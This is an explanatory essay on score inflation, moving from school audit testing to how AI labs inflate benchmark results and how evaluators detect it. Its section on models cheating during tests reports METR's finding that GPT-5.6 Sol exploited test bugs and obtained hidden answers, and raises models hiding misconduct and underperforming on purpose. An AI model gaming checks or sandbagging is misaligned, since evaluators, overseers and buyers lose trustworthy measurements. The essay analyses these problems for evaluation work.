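Universities have no independent measure of how much their students' work has improved. For school tests, researchers can get one by giving pupils a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared them for. If scores on the official test rise much faster than scores on the second, much of the rise is probably inflation. This method is called audit testing, and it is similar to checking a bookkeeping model on a fresh batch of ledgers.

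Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, used it in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The district published its test results and pressured schools to raise them. It used one commercial multiple-choice test (Test C) until 1986, then switched to a similar one (Test B). In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. Scores are in grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the national average for third-graders in spring and 0.1 is one month of schooling.

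| Year | Mathematics test | Median school's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, the district's official test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year as the official test | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, still the official test | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, no longer in use | 3.83 |

Scores dropped when the district switched from Test C to Test B, then recovered as schools got used to the new test. By 1990, scores on Test C had fallen by about four months of schooling. Test B had more recent and tougher national norms, and on comparable norms the 1990 result for Test C was a grade equivalent of only 3.7, about six months below the result for Test B. The district had also scored 3.7 on Test B when it was new, which suggests that pupils had made little real progress in mathematics since 1987. The two tests have different scales, though, so the match may be partly luck.

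Pupils might have done worse on Test C because it didn't count and they didn't try. To check, the researchers gave another group a second version of Test B, with different questions, a few weeks after the official one. Scores on the two versions differed by no more than a month of schooling or two percentile points, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. The result also suggests that teachers had not simply drilled the exact questions, although extra practice could have hidden a small effect of low effort or drilling. Most of the inflation probably came from preparing pupils for the topics and question types of Test B, which is the school counterpart of training a model on the test task.

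The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content as Test B with different question types, including open-ended ones, and used results from two other districts to adjust for its difficulty. Pupils scored 15 percentile points lower on it than on Test B in mathematics and 7 points lower in reading. The reading results were less consistent. When pupils took both B and C in 1990, their median grade equivalent in reading was the same on each. Reading scores on Test B had risen by only one grade-equivalent month since 1987, so there was less gain to explain.

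Inflation also varied widely between schools. In mathematics, five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, one by more than three years. Another five scored slightly higher on Test C. Parents who used Test B to compare schools could therefore have picked the wrong one. The researchers had expected more inflation in schools with more minority pupils, but found essentially no relationship.

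*Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that this study doesn't identify the district or the tests. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality, and one of their main sites still withdrew weeks before testing because of the political risk. The anonymity doesn't undermine their comparisons, but it makes them hard for anyone else to repeat.

Texas students had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to finish high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared TAAS results with those from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carries no rewards or penalties. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on TAAS, depending on the racial or ethnic group, but by only about 0.13 to 0.15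 on NAEP. The gap between black and white students shrank substantially on TAAS but grew slightly on NAEP.

Texas students did improve. Their fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43, well above the national gain, but their scores on the state test rose even more. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* notes that another team at the research organisation RAND had just celebrated Texas's NAEP gains. Some of the gap between the two gains could be real learning that NAEP doesn't cover, because Texas wrote its test to match its own curriculum. But the state also released its questions every year and replaced them with very similar ones, which made narrow practice easy. Klein and colleagues thought such practice was a plausible cause of the gap but had no direct evidence of it.

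They also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. But the correlation between schools' average scores on the state mathematics test and on the other mathematics test was only 0.02. Among individual students it was 0.46, so the state test could still help identify stronger students, but it was almost useless for identifying better schools. We would expect this if some schools prepared their students for the state test much more than others did. With so few schools, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.45, and the schools were not a representative sample.

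### Cover letters

Degrees, grades and test scores inflated over years, but AI weakened the cover letter as a signal within months by making it easy to write. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where freelancers send employers a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, on a scale from 0 to 18. They measured effort as the time between when a worker first opened the job post and when they applied.

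Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, workers' proposals worked much like education in Spence's model. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better, and those who put in more effort were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A proposal one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26.

In April 2023 the website introduced a one-click tool for writing proposals. The average score rose from 5.2 before ChatGPT to 7.5 in the months after March 2024, and to 11.9 for proposals written with the tool. Among the proposals written with the tool, those that took more effort tended to score lower. Across all proposals, a better score no longer predicted a five-star job, and its value to employers fell to about $15. Scores were more spread out than before, so the proposals had not become all alike.

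To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and then removed the written signal. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Past ratings and other visible traits did little to help, because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. The real market may have changed less, since employers still gave proposals some weight.

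Other studies found changes in the same direction but different effects. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The letters improved mostly in standard passages that recruiters care little about. In an experiment described by Columbia Business School, AI made evaluators only 4–9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones.

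### What carries over to AI labs

A lab has the same incentive to inflate scores as the school in the model of grade inflation, and may do so even though it would be better off if it could commit to honesty. The lab has less reason to hold back, because a school that inflates grades hurts its own good students, while a lab with one leading model mostly hurts its rivals and its own future credibility.

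There are also so few leading labs that an evaluator could audit all of them, while Koretz and colleagues could only sample schools in a single district. But with so few labs, the evaluator couldn't reliably tell whether weaker labs inflate their scores more. Labs also have no equivalent of Harvard's faculty meeting, where a majority can bind everyone.

Audits are much easier to run on models than on children. An evaluator can give a released model an old test and a new one on the same day, and repeat both as often as the budget allows. If each run starts afresh, neither fatigue nor practice from the first test affects the second. The evaluator still has to show that both tests measure the same skill, which was the difficulty in Texas. A developer could also have trained the model to underperform on one of them.

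Evaluators can also replace an AI test within months, while the school district had used Test B for four years by the time of the audit. Early replacement gives labs less time to prepare but makes progress harder to follow. When the district's scores fell in 1987, nobody could tell how much of the drop came from an unfamiliar test and how much from tougher norms. The district could not give the new test to the third-graders of 1986 as they were then, but an AI evaluator can run last year's models on a new test and measure progress directly, provided the developers still make those models available.

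## How can a lab raise its score without a matching gain in capability?

An AI lab can prepare a model for one particular test, which is mostly how schools inflated their results. It also has options that schools lack. It can test dozens of versions of a model and publish only the best result, or choose test conditions that suit its model. The model may also cheat, with or without the lab's knowledge.

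### Publishing the best of many versions

A lab can raise its score without improving its model by publishing only the best of N results, which is known as best-of-N selection. Suppose a lab submits 27 copies of one model to a test whose scores have a standard error of 10 points. Each copy has about a 2% chance of scoring 20 or more points too high, but there is a 46% chance that at least one of them will. On average, the best of the 27 scores about 20 points above the model's true level. The best of two would score about 6 points too high and the best of 100 about 25, so most of the gain comes from the first few dozen copies.

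A lab that keeps only its luckiest result turns random error into inflation, which lasts until someone tests the model again.

Labs have had the chance to do this on Arena, the website where people vote between two anonymous answers. Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, converts the votes into scores on a scale where the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score)/400)).

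An error of 20 points on this scale is almost as large as the gap between the first and fourth labs in March 2026. A year earlier, Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment depended on these scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let some developers test several unreleased models at once under code names, see the results, and publish only the one they preferred. The study examined 2 million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. The researchers attributed the code-named models to developers by asking each model who had trained it. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, and another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for images, but found none from academic labs.

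*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports in its conference abstract that one developer tested 27 private variants and then released a single model, which took second place. The count for Meta may be unusually high because Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models. Models can also be wrong about who made them. The paper's lead authors disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on Arena.

The researchers could not see the scores of other companies' private models, so they ran two small experiments with Cohere's own. They first submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. They then submitted two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different benchmarks. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

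Arena objected that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so there is no evidence of a real difference. This is correct, but a lab that can see both scores will publish the higher one and so benefit from chance. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of roughly 10 if these are the usual 95% margins. Two identical copies would then typically score about 12 points apart. The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model is about twice its standard error, so at least part of it is probably real.

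*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two figures for how much a lab could gain by testing more versions of a model. The simulated gain is about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary box, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text and appendix. The second figure is more credible. Arena had objected to a claim of more than 100 points, and the summary probably kept a number from an earlier draft.

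Even the lower figure depends on an assumption about how much the versions differ. For the best of 20 to gain 50 points, their true scores would need a standard deviation of about 26. The researchers' one real pair fits that, but one pair is very little evidence. Arena complained that they had chosen the spread arbitrarily.

Arena's estimate is much closer to Singh and colleagues' when a lab tests identical copies of one model. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. Singh and colleagues calculate that the best of 50 copies would then score about 18 points too high, but their formula somewhat overestimates the gain. An exact calculation gives 14 points, and Arena estimates 11.

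### Luck, fit and quality

Arena also argues that selection is mostly good. It says that bias from luck soon disappears as new votes come in, and that any sizeable gain that remains must come from a better model. On this view, a benchmark that helps labs find their best version is working as intended.

A version of a model can be better at winning Arena votes without being better at anything else. Suppose 27 versions differ independently in general quality, appeal to Arena's voters (through a friendlier tone, say) and luck in the voting, with standard deviations of 12, 16 and 10 Arena points respectively. Their scores then have a standard deviation of √(12² + 16² + 10²), or about 22 points. The highest-scoring version will on average score 45 points above the typical one. Each component contributes to that lead in proportion to its variance, so about 13 of the points come from quality, 23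 from voter appeal and 9 from luck.

Fresh votes would remove the nine points of luck but leave the 23 points of voter appeal. If the lab could collect unlimited votes before choosing, it would pick a version with a true lead of about 40 points, 14 from quality and 26 from voter appeal. More voting makes the score a better measure of what Arena's voters like, which is useful to someone building a chatbot for similar people, but an accountant choosing a bookkeeping model would care mainly about the 14 points of quality.

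Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its reply, it promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The policy of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, goes further in one respect, since it treats the score of any model that Arena tested before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Developers may still test several versions and see the results privately. (Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to forbid them to withdraw scores.)

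Fresh votes correct an inflated score better when the old votes are discarded. If a lab picks the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies of a model after each has received 3,000 votes, that copy's score is about 13 points too high. Pooling 3,000 fresh votes with the old ones would halve the error, while using only the fresh votes would remove it on average.

Arena's handling of older models can also distort the ranking without any lab trying to inflate its score. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Over the same period, users asked more questions in languages other than English and more about coding and mathematics. A model that drops out keeps a rating based on the old questions. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through such a shift changed the order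 of the others. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

### Llama 4

A lab can also enter a different model from the one it releases, as Meta did on Arena with Llama 4 in April 2025. In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena said that Meta's entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, added the public version to the site, and changed its rules. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a developer whose model is on the leaderboard before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If it releases a different one, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again.

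When a lab privately tests several models and releases the one voters prefer, users at least get whatever quality came with its appeal to voters. But if the lab releases a different model, the winner's score is evidence about that model only to the extent that the two are similar.

Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving on bad terms and harshly criticized the company's whole AI operation, so he may not be neutral, but his account fits what Arena had found at the time.

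A lab that uses a different model for each benchmark can report a set of scores that no single model could achieve. Suppose a lab has three versions of a bookkeeping model and three tests, of ledgers, invoices and tax returns. One version scores 80, 70 and 60 on them, another 60, 80 and 70, and another 70, 60 and 80. Each averages 70. If the lab reports the best score on each test under one product name, buyers will see three real scores that average 80, which is 10 points higher than the average of any version they could buy.

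### Choosing the conditions

Even with only one version of a model, a lab can raise its score by running it at a higher effort level. Artificial Analysis scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at five effort levels, and the results ranged from 43 at low effort to 57 at maximum. That 14-point range is much wider than the gaps between the leading labs' best models. It put the cost per task at $1.42 at low effort and $6.24 at maximum. The higher score isn't inflated for a customer who pays for maximum effort, but a customer who sees 57 in a headline and runs the model at medium effort gets a model that scores 52.

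Differences in effort can also make progress look faster than it is. If last year's model ran at low effort and this year's ran at maximum effort, some of the rise in the score comes from using more compute per task, which the lab could have done with the old model too.

A lab's model can rank higher at a setting that most customers cannot buy. In the first week of September 2026, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models or updates, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) and later coverage show. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on the Artificial Analysis index at its "max" setting, which put it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. But Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) explains that only Meta's partners could use that setting, in a limited preview. The version on general sale scored 61, which put it in a four-way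 tie with models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

GPT-6 Astra, released the next day, also scored 61, no higher than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis, quoted in Willison (2026), put Astra five points below Fable 5.1 running at "max with fallback", meaning another model could take over when Fable refused a task. Fable's score of 66 is therefore for two models together. This was a fair test of what an Anthropic customer would get, but a weaker measure of Fable alone.

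On the same evaluator's index of coding agents, Astra scored two points higher than Sol at about the same cost, and it matched the older Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task. A reader who cared about price could reasonably have ranked Astra above a model with a higher headline score.

That week, Meta said that Muse Spark 1.3 could compete with the strongest coding systems while using fewer tokens and fewer calls to outside tools. But independent tests found higher costs per task and mixed results, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* (2026). Meta's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol was also out of date within a day, because OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

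The widest gap was on ARC-AGI-3, a newer version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test. OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 99.9%. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* contrasts this with a figure of 63% from the organisation that measures the benchmark. Chance could not plausibly produce a 37-point gap on a test of any size, so the two figures almost certainly come from different conditions. Each may be accurate for its own conditions, but a reader who sees only one cannot tell how much the conditions mattered.

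Labs sometimes have good reasons to test a model that customers can't use. OpenAI ran Astra without its production safeguards on two tests of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, against 78.5% for Sol, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, against 30.3% for Sol. Testing without safeguards is the right way to judge how dangerous the model could be, because safeguards can fail. But the scores probably overstate how well the ordinary version would perform for a security company that is considering buying it.

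A lab can also skew a comparison by giving its own model more attempts than a rival's. If its bookkeeping model gets five attempts at each ledger and an identical rival gets only one, the lab can show a lead of 79% to 70%. A footnote may disclose the difference in attempts, but a journalist who copies the table may well omit the footnote.

Labs also choose which tests and rivals to include in the results they publish. For example, two labs might have models that are equally good overall and run the same 20 benchmarks. If the difference between their scores varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 4 points, each lab will lead on about 10 tests, by about 3 points on average. If each publishes only the tests on which it leads, buyers will see two accurate tables, each showing its own lab ahead on every test.

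The choice of tests affects scores even when an independent evaluator makes it. In early September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was a point ahead of Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. After Artificial Analysis revised the index, it listed Astra at 57 and Muse Spark 1.3 at 37, both at maximum effort. The two scores may come from different versions of the revised index, so the size of the new gap is uncertain. But Astra's score was only 4 points lower than at launch, so a general increase in difficulty would probably explain little of Muse Spark's 25-point fall. An independent evaluator has no obvious reason to prefer one mix of tests over another, but a lab that writes its own launch table has a reason to choose tests that favor its model.

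### Training on the test and training for it

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because labs train on text from the web, where people post and discuss benchmark questions. A filter that removes only exact copies will miss paraphrases and translations. Branford and Kraft (2026) point out in *The Benchmark Trap* that a contaminated score may reflect memory rather than performance.

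The effect on a score is easy to work out if we know how many items leaked:

inflation = share of items leaked × (accuracy on leaked items − accuracy the model would have had on them).

Suppose 60 of the 500 ledgers, or 12%, were in the training data. A model that would normally correct 70% of ledgers corrects 95% of those it has seen. Its score rises by 0.12 × 25 = 3 points, to 73%. A weaker model that would normally correct 50% gains 0.12 × 45 = 5.4 points from the same leak. The true gap between the two models is 20 points, but the measured gap is 17.6. When both models have seen the same items, contamination helps the weaker one more, and this kind of inflation does the most harm to a ranking. If only the weaker lab had trained on the leaked ledgers, the measured gap would shrink further, to 14.6 points.

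Nobody outside the lab knows how accurate the model would have been on the leaked items without the leak. Researchers can compare its results on leaked and clean items, but the leaked ones may be easier, since popular textbook problems are the most likely to be widely posted online. If the model would have corrected 80% of the leaked ledgers anyway, the leak added 1.8 points, not 3.

Testers can also write new items that are unlikely to be in a model's training data. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data included old software flaws, which might have raised its score on ExploitBench, so it built another version of the test using flaws from June to August 2026. A lab can also have test material without any leak. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and, according to Branford and Kraft, agreed only verbally not to train on it.

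A lab can also train on the test task, preparing the model for the test's kind of question and format without using its actual items. For the ledger test, it might generate 50,000 practice ledgers laid out like the institute's, each with one error. A search of the training data for leaked items would find none. Branford and Kraft describe a suspicion that developers have done something similar for SWE-bench, a coding test, by choosing training examples that closely resemble its tasks.

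Singh and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of practice by training one fairly small model in three ways that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena conversations. They had each version answer 500 difficult questions from ArenaHard, a fixed test that Arena built from its users' questions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged whether each answer was better than one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also gave all three versions the multiple-choice test MMLU.

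| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues didn't tune the training for the best result, and they think large labs with more Arena data could gain more.

Arena replied that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues note that rankings on the two have a 98.6% correlation. But that correlation comes from models that mostly had not trained for ArenaHard in this way, and it could weaken once models do, because a model might learn to write answers that score better with GPT-4o but no better with people.

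It is also unclear how much of the gain is inflation, because MMLU tests knowledge and a model could become much better at conversation without knowing any more facts. A stronger check would have used fresh conversations from another website, as Koretz and colleagues used a second test of the same subject. If the model had improved half as much there, half the gain would have been real.

A lab can use earlier questions from Arena to prepare for later ones, because some questions recur even though users can ask anything they like. Of the questions that Cohere's models received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January 2025, and about 9% came up in the same or nearly the same form.

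Access to those questions was very unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) received under 30% combined. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's votes, while a model from the start-up Reka took part in at most 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

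A lab that tests more versions also collects more questions. Cohere collected 5.9% of Arena's questions with one version on the site and 19.4% with three. Private testing can therefore raise a lab's score in two ways, by giving it more results to choose from and more material to train on. In terms of the earlier model of gaming, the labs with the most access had the most gaming ability. If they were also the strongest labs, the ranking may have been less distorted than the scores.

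### Models that cheat during the test

A model can also get credit for a task without doing it. In an automated test, a program checks the model's work, often on the same computer system as the model. A capable model may find a fault in the checking program, or a file containing the expected answer. If it can search the web, it may find the answers to a public benchmark there. This can happen without the lab intending it, because a model trained on millions of automatically graded exercises may have learned to do whatever passes the check.

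In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, published a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in which the model's cheating made the result almost impossible to interpret. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

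METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some cases, Sol obtained information about hidden checks or the expected answer. METR's estimate therefore depended on how it treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

| How METR counts the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
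|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the test can measure reliably |

The estimates differ so much because the longest tasks largely determine where a model's success rate falls to one half. If Sol gets credit for cheating on those tasks, its success rate barely drops across the task lengths tested, and the estimate is far longer than the longest task. If METR excludes the cheating runs, it has no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

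Suppose a test asks a model to correct 500 ledgers. The model corrects 300 honestly, gets 120 wrong, and cheats on the other 80 by finding the answers. Its score is 60% if cheating counts as failure and 76% if it counts as success. Without cheating, it would have scored somewhere in that range, since it might have corrected none of the 80 by itself or all of them. Leaving out the 80 gives 300/420, or 71%, which is right only if the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, 71% is too high.

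METR's usual method is therefore cautious and can understate a model's ability. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Sol's behavior had spoiled METR's own test, so an independent evaluator had to rely in part on the developer's scores.

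OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it was published. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and the post is unflattering to OpenAI. Still, METR warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

METR believes that how much a model cheats can depend on the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks. Two evaluators could therefore get different scores from the same model because one stated the rules more clearly. A customer could also see more or less cheating than METR did.

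Evaluators can only discount the cheating they detect. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Outsiders usually don't get this access, and it may well make cheating easier to spot. Suppose an evaluator of the ledger test catches 50 of the 80 cases and counts them as failures. The other 30 count as successes, and the model scores 66% instead of 60%. If next year's model is no better at bookkeeping and cheats just as often, but hides it well enough that the evaluator catches only 20 cases, its score will rise to 72%. The evaluator will report that the model has improved and that it cheats less. METR similarly worries that future models may show less misconduct because they have learned to avoid detection.

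## When do scores stop separating strong models from weak ones?

A benchmark can fail to separate strong models from weak ones even when no lab games it and no model cheats. Its items may have become too easy for all the leading models, or there may be too few of them to detect a small difference. Some items may be faulty, and some models may have seen more of the answers than others.

### Saturation

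A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to its ceiling that it hardly distinguishes them. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a clear example. In OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra, six models from three labs scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on it. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came second with 95.3%, but it came last on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 19.1% to Astra's 57.9%. The two tests measure different skills, but nobody could have predicted from the GPQA scores that the models differed so much on any skill.

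The gap between two models' scores shrinks near the ceiling even if their abilities remain as far apart as before. Suppose one bookkeeping model corrects 50% of the 500 ledgers and a better one corrects 60%, and both then improve equally on the log-odds scale that test designers commonly use for ability. When the weaker model reaches 95%, the better one reaches only 96.6%, so its lead has fallen from 10 points to 1.6. Random error falls proportionally less, from about 2.2 points to 1.0.

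One very high score is not enough to saturate a test in this sense. OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%, but Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the same table. The test still separated those two models, but it has no room left to show that a later model is better than Astra.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with older ones saturated more often. They distinguish saturation from "stagnation", in which the top models score close together but well below the ceiling, so a better model might still pull ahead. Their index can't really separate the two because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling.

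The "nearly half" also depends on a statistical choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n items as if it had √n, so a 500-item test counts as about 22 items. If the top five models on such a test scored between 77.5% and 82.5%, the saturation index would be 0.84 out of 1, which is classed as high. With all 500 items in the formula, it would be 0.02, which is classed as low. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed little, so the link between saturation and age is more reliable than the "nearly half" figure.

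In a study of 60 benchmarks, keeping test data private did not protect a benchmark from saturation, but only four of the 60 were private. Expert-curated benchmarks resisted saturation better, though differences in age may explain part of that.

### Sampling error

If a model gets a share p of n items right, the standard error of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. If a second model takes a separate test of the same kind, luck affects both scores, and the gap between them has a standard error of √2 × 1.8, or 2.5 points. By the usual 95% standard, the scores must differ by about twice that, or 5 points, before we can attribute the gap to anything but luck.

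An evaluator can detect smaller gaps by giving both models the same items and comparing their results item by item. Both models will usually pass the easiest ledgers and fail the hardest, so an unusually easy or hard batch moves both scores together without changing the gap. Suppose one model corrects 400 of 500 ledgers and the other corrects 420. Their results differ on only 80 ledgers, with the better model alone correcting 50 and the weaker alone correcting 30. The standard error of the gap is then about √80/500, or 1.8 points. A gap of 3.5 points is now enough to separate the models, and this one is 4. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, their results would have differed on about 148 ledgers, and comparing item by item would not have reduced the standard error.

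Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found much the same pattern on real benchmarks, including the coding test SWE-bench Verified. When each model answers each item once, the standard error of the gap between two models' scores is typically about as large as that of a single score. Repeating the test helps further, because random variation in a model's answers usually matters more than variation from the choice of items. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 items, two models near 50% must differ by about 11 points for an evaluator who compares only their totals to tell them apart. Comparing the models item by item cuts this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers cuts it to between 2 and 4. But repetition can't remove the variation from the choice of items, and readers can't compare items when a launch table gives only totals.

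These figures may be too optimistic. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The 5-point threshold would rise to between 8 and 12 points if the same were true of it.

Many gaps in launch tables are smaller than that. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work on a computer, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Fable 5.2 at 74.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%. Vellum, a software company, gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for an earlier set of models on the same test. With errors that large, two separately tested models would have to differ by about 10 to 12 points for the gap to be distinguishable from chance. Fable 5.2 may well be better than Astra at this work, but the 6.5-point gap is weak evidence for it.

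### Faulty items and unequal exposure

Adding more items would not fix a test whose items are faulty. Suppose a test marks every correction wrong on 15% of its ledgers and right on another 10%. Two models that would correct 80% and 84% of sound ledgers then score 70% and 73%. The better model is still ahead, but the faults have cut its lead from four points to three and lowered the highest possible score to 85%.

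Faulty items can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one if they reward having seen the answers. Suppose 80 of the 500 ledgers accept only a correction worded exactly like the institute's. One model corrects 80% of the other 420 and fails all 80, so it passes 336 and scores 67%. Another corrects only 75% of the 420 but has seen the answer key and remembers the wording for 40 of the faulty ledgers, so it passes 355 and scores 71%. Adding more ledgers of the same kind would only make buyers more confident in the wrong ranking.

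### Why good items run out

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, combine most of these causes in one model. It starts from the same sum as S = q + b + e, but divides the noise e by the benchmark's "validity". If validity halves, the variance of the noise quadruples. Each item contributes to validity an amount equal to

weight × φ(difficulty − frontier) × (1 − exposure).

The frontier is the capability of the best current models. Exposure runs from 0 for an item developers can't predict to 1 for one they can predict completely. The curve φ peaks at zero, so an item discriminates best when its difficulty matches the frontier.

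Suppose φ halves with each unit of distance between an item's difficulty and the frontier, and a benchmark has three equally weighted, unexposed items with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3. When the frontier is at 3, validity is 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.75. When the frontier reaches 5, validity falls to about 0.44, a quarter of its earlier value, and the variance of the noise is 16 times as large. If the items are also half exposed by then, validity is half that, about 0.22.

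Esposito and Zhang argue that the obvious remedy, adding items at the new frontier, becomes more and more expensive. The people who write these items must know their field very well and know how capable models fail. Ten thousand ordinary annotators can't replace a hundred such people, because they mostly write items of easy or medium difficulty.

They also argue that private producers will supply too few of these items, because a good public benchmark benefits labs, buyers and regulators who didn't pay for it. Suppose spending I million dollars on a benchmark creates 4√I million dollars of value in total. Society does best if the producer spends $4 million. A producer that captures only half the value will spend $1 million.

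Several of these conclusions are assumptions in the model. Esposito and Zhang assume that φ peaks at the frontier, that exposure weakens an item, that harder items cost increasingly more, and that producers capture only part of a benchmark's value. It follows that easy items provide less signal as models improve and, with diminishing returns, that producers underspend. But the peak in φ doesn't by itself guarantee that the hardest items supply a growing share of the remaining signal. In the example above, the hardest item supplied 57% of validity at both frontiers.

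It is reasonable to assume that a test item separates models best when they pass it about half the time. In the simplest standard statistical model of test items, the information an item provides about an AI model is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the AI model's chance of passing. An item that the best models pass 95% of the time provides about a fifth as much information about them as one they pass half the time.

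The assumption about cost has less support. Esposito and Zhang use pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. The premium workers earned over their main job was about 28 percentage points higher on the hardest quarter of tasks than on the easiest quarter. Harder work evidently costs more, but the comparison doesn't show that the cost accelerates as tasks get harder, and not all the tasks were benchmark items.

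Testers can sometimes avoid the problem by setting items that they can't solve themselves. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a set of open mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check. These are hard to find, but nobody needs to know the answers in advance. Epoch AI also gave models photographs of furniture parts and an IKEA manual, and asked which step each part first appears in. This test took little expertise to write, and the best models scored about 40% on it in the spring of 2026. Still, Epoch AI agrees that the newer kinds of benchmark generally take more time and money.

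### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro

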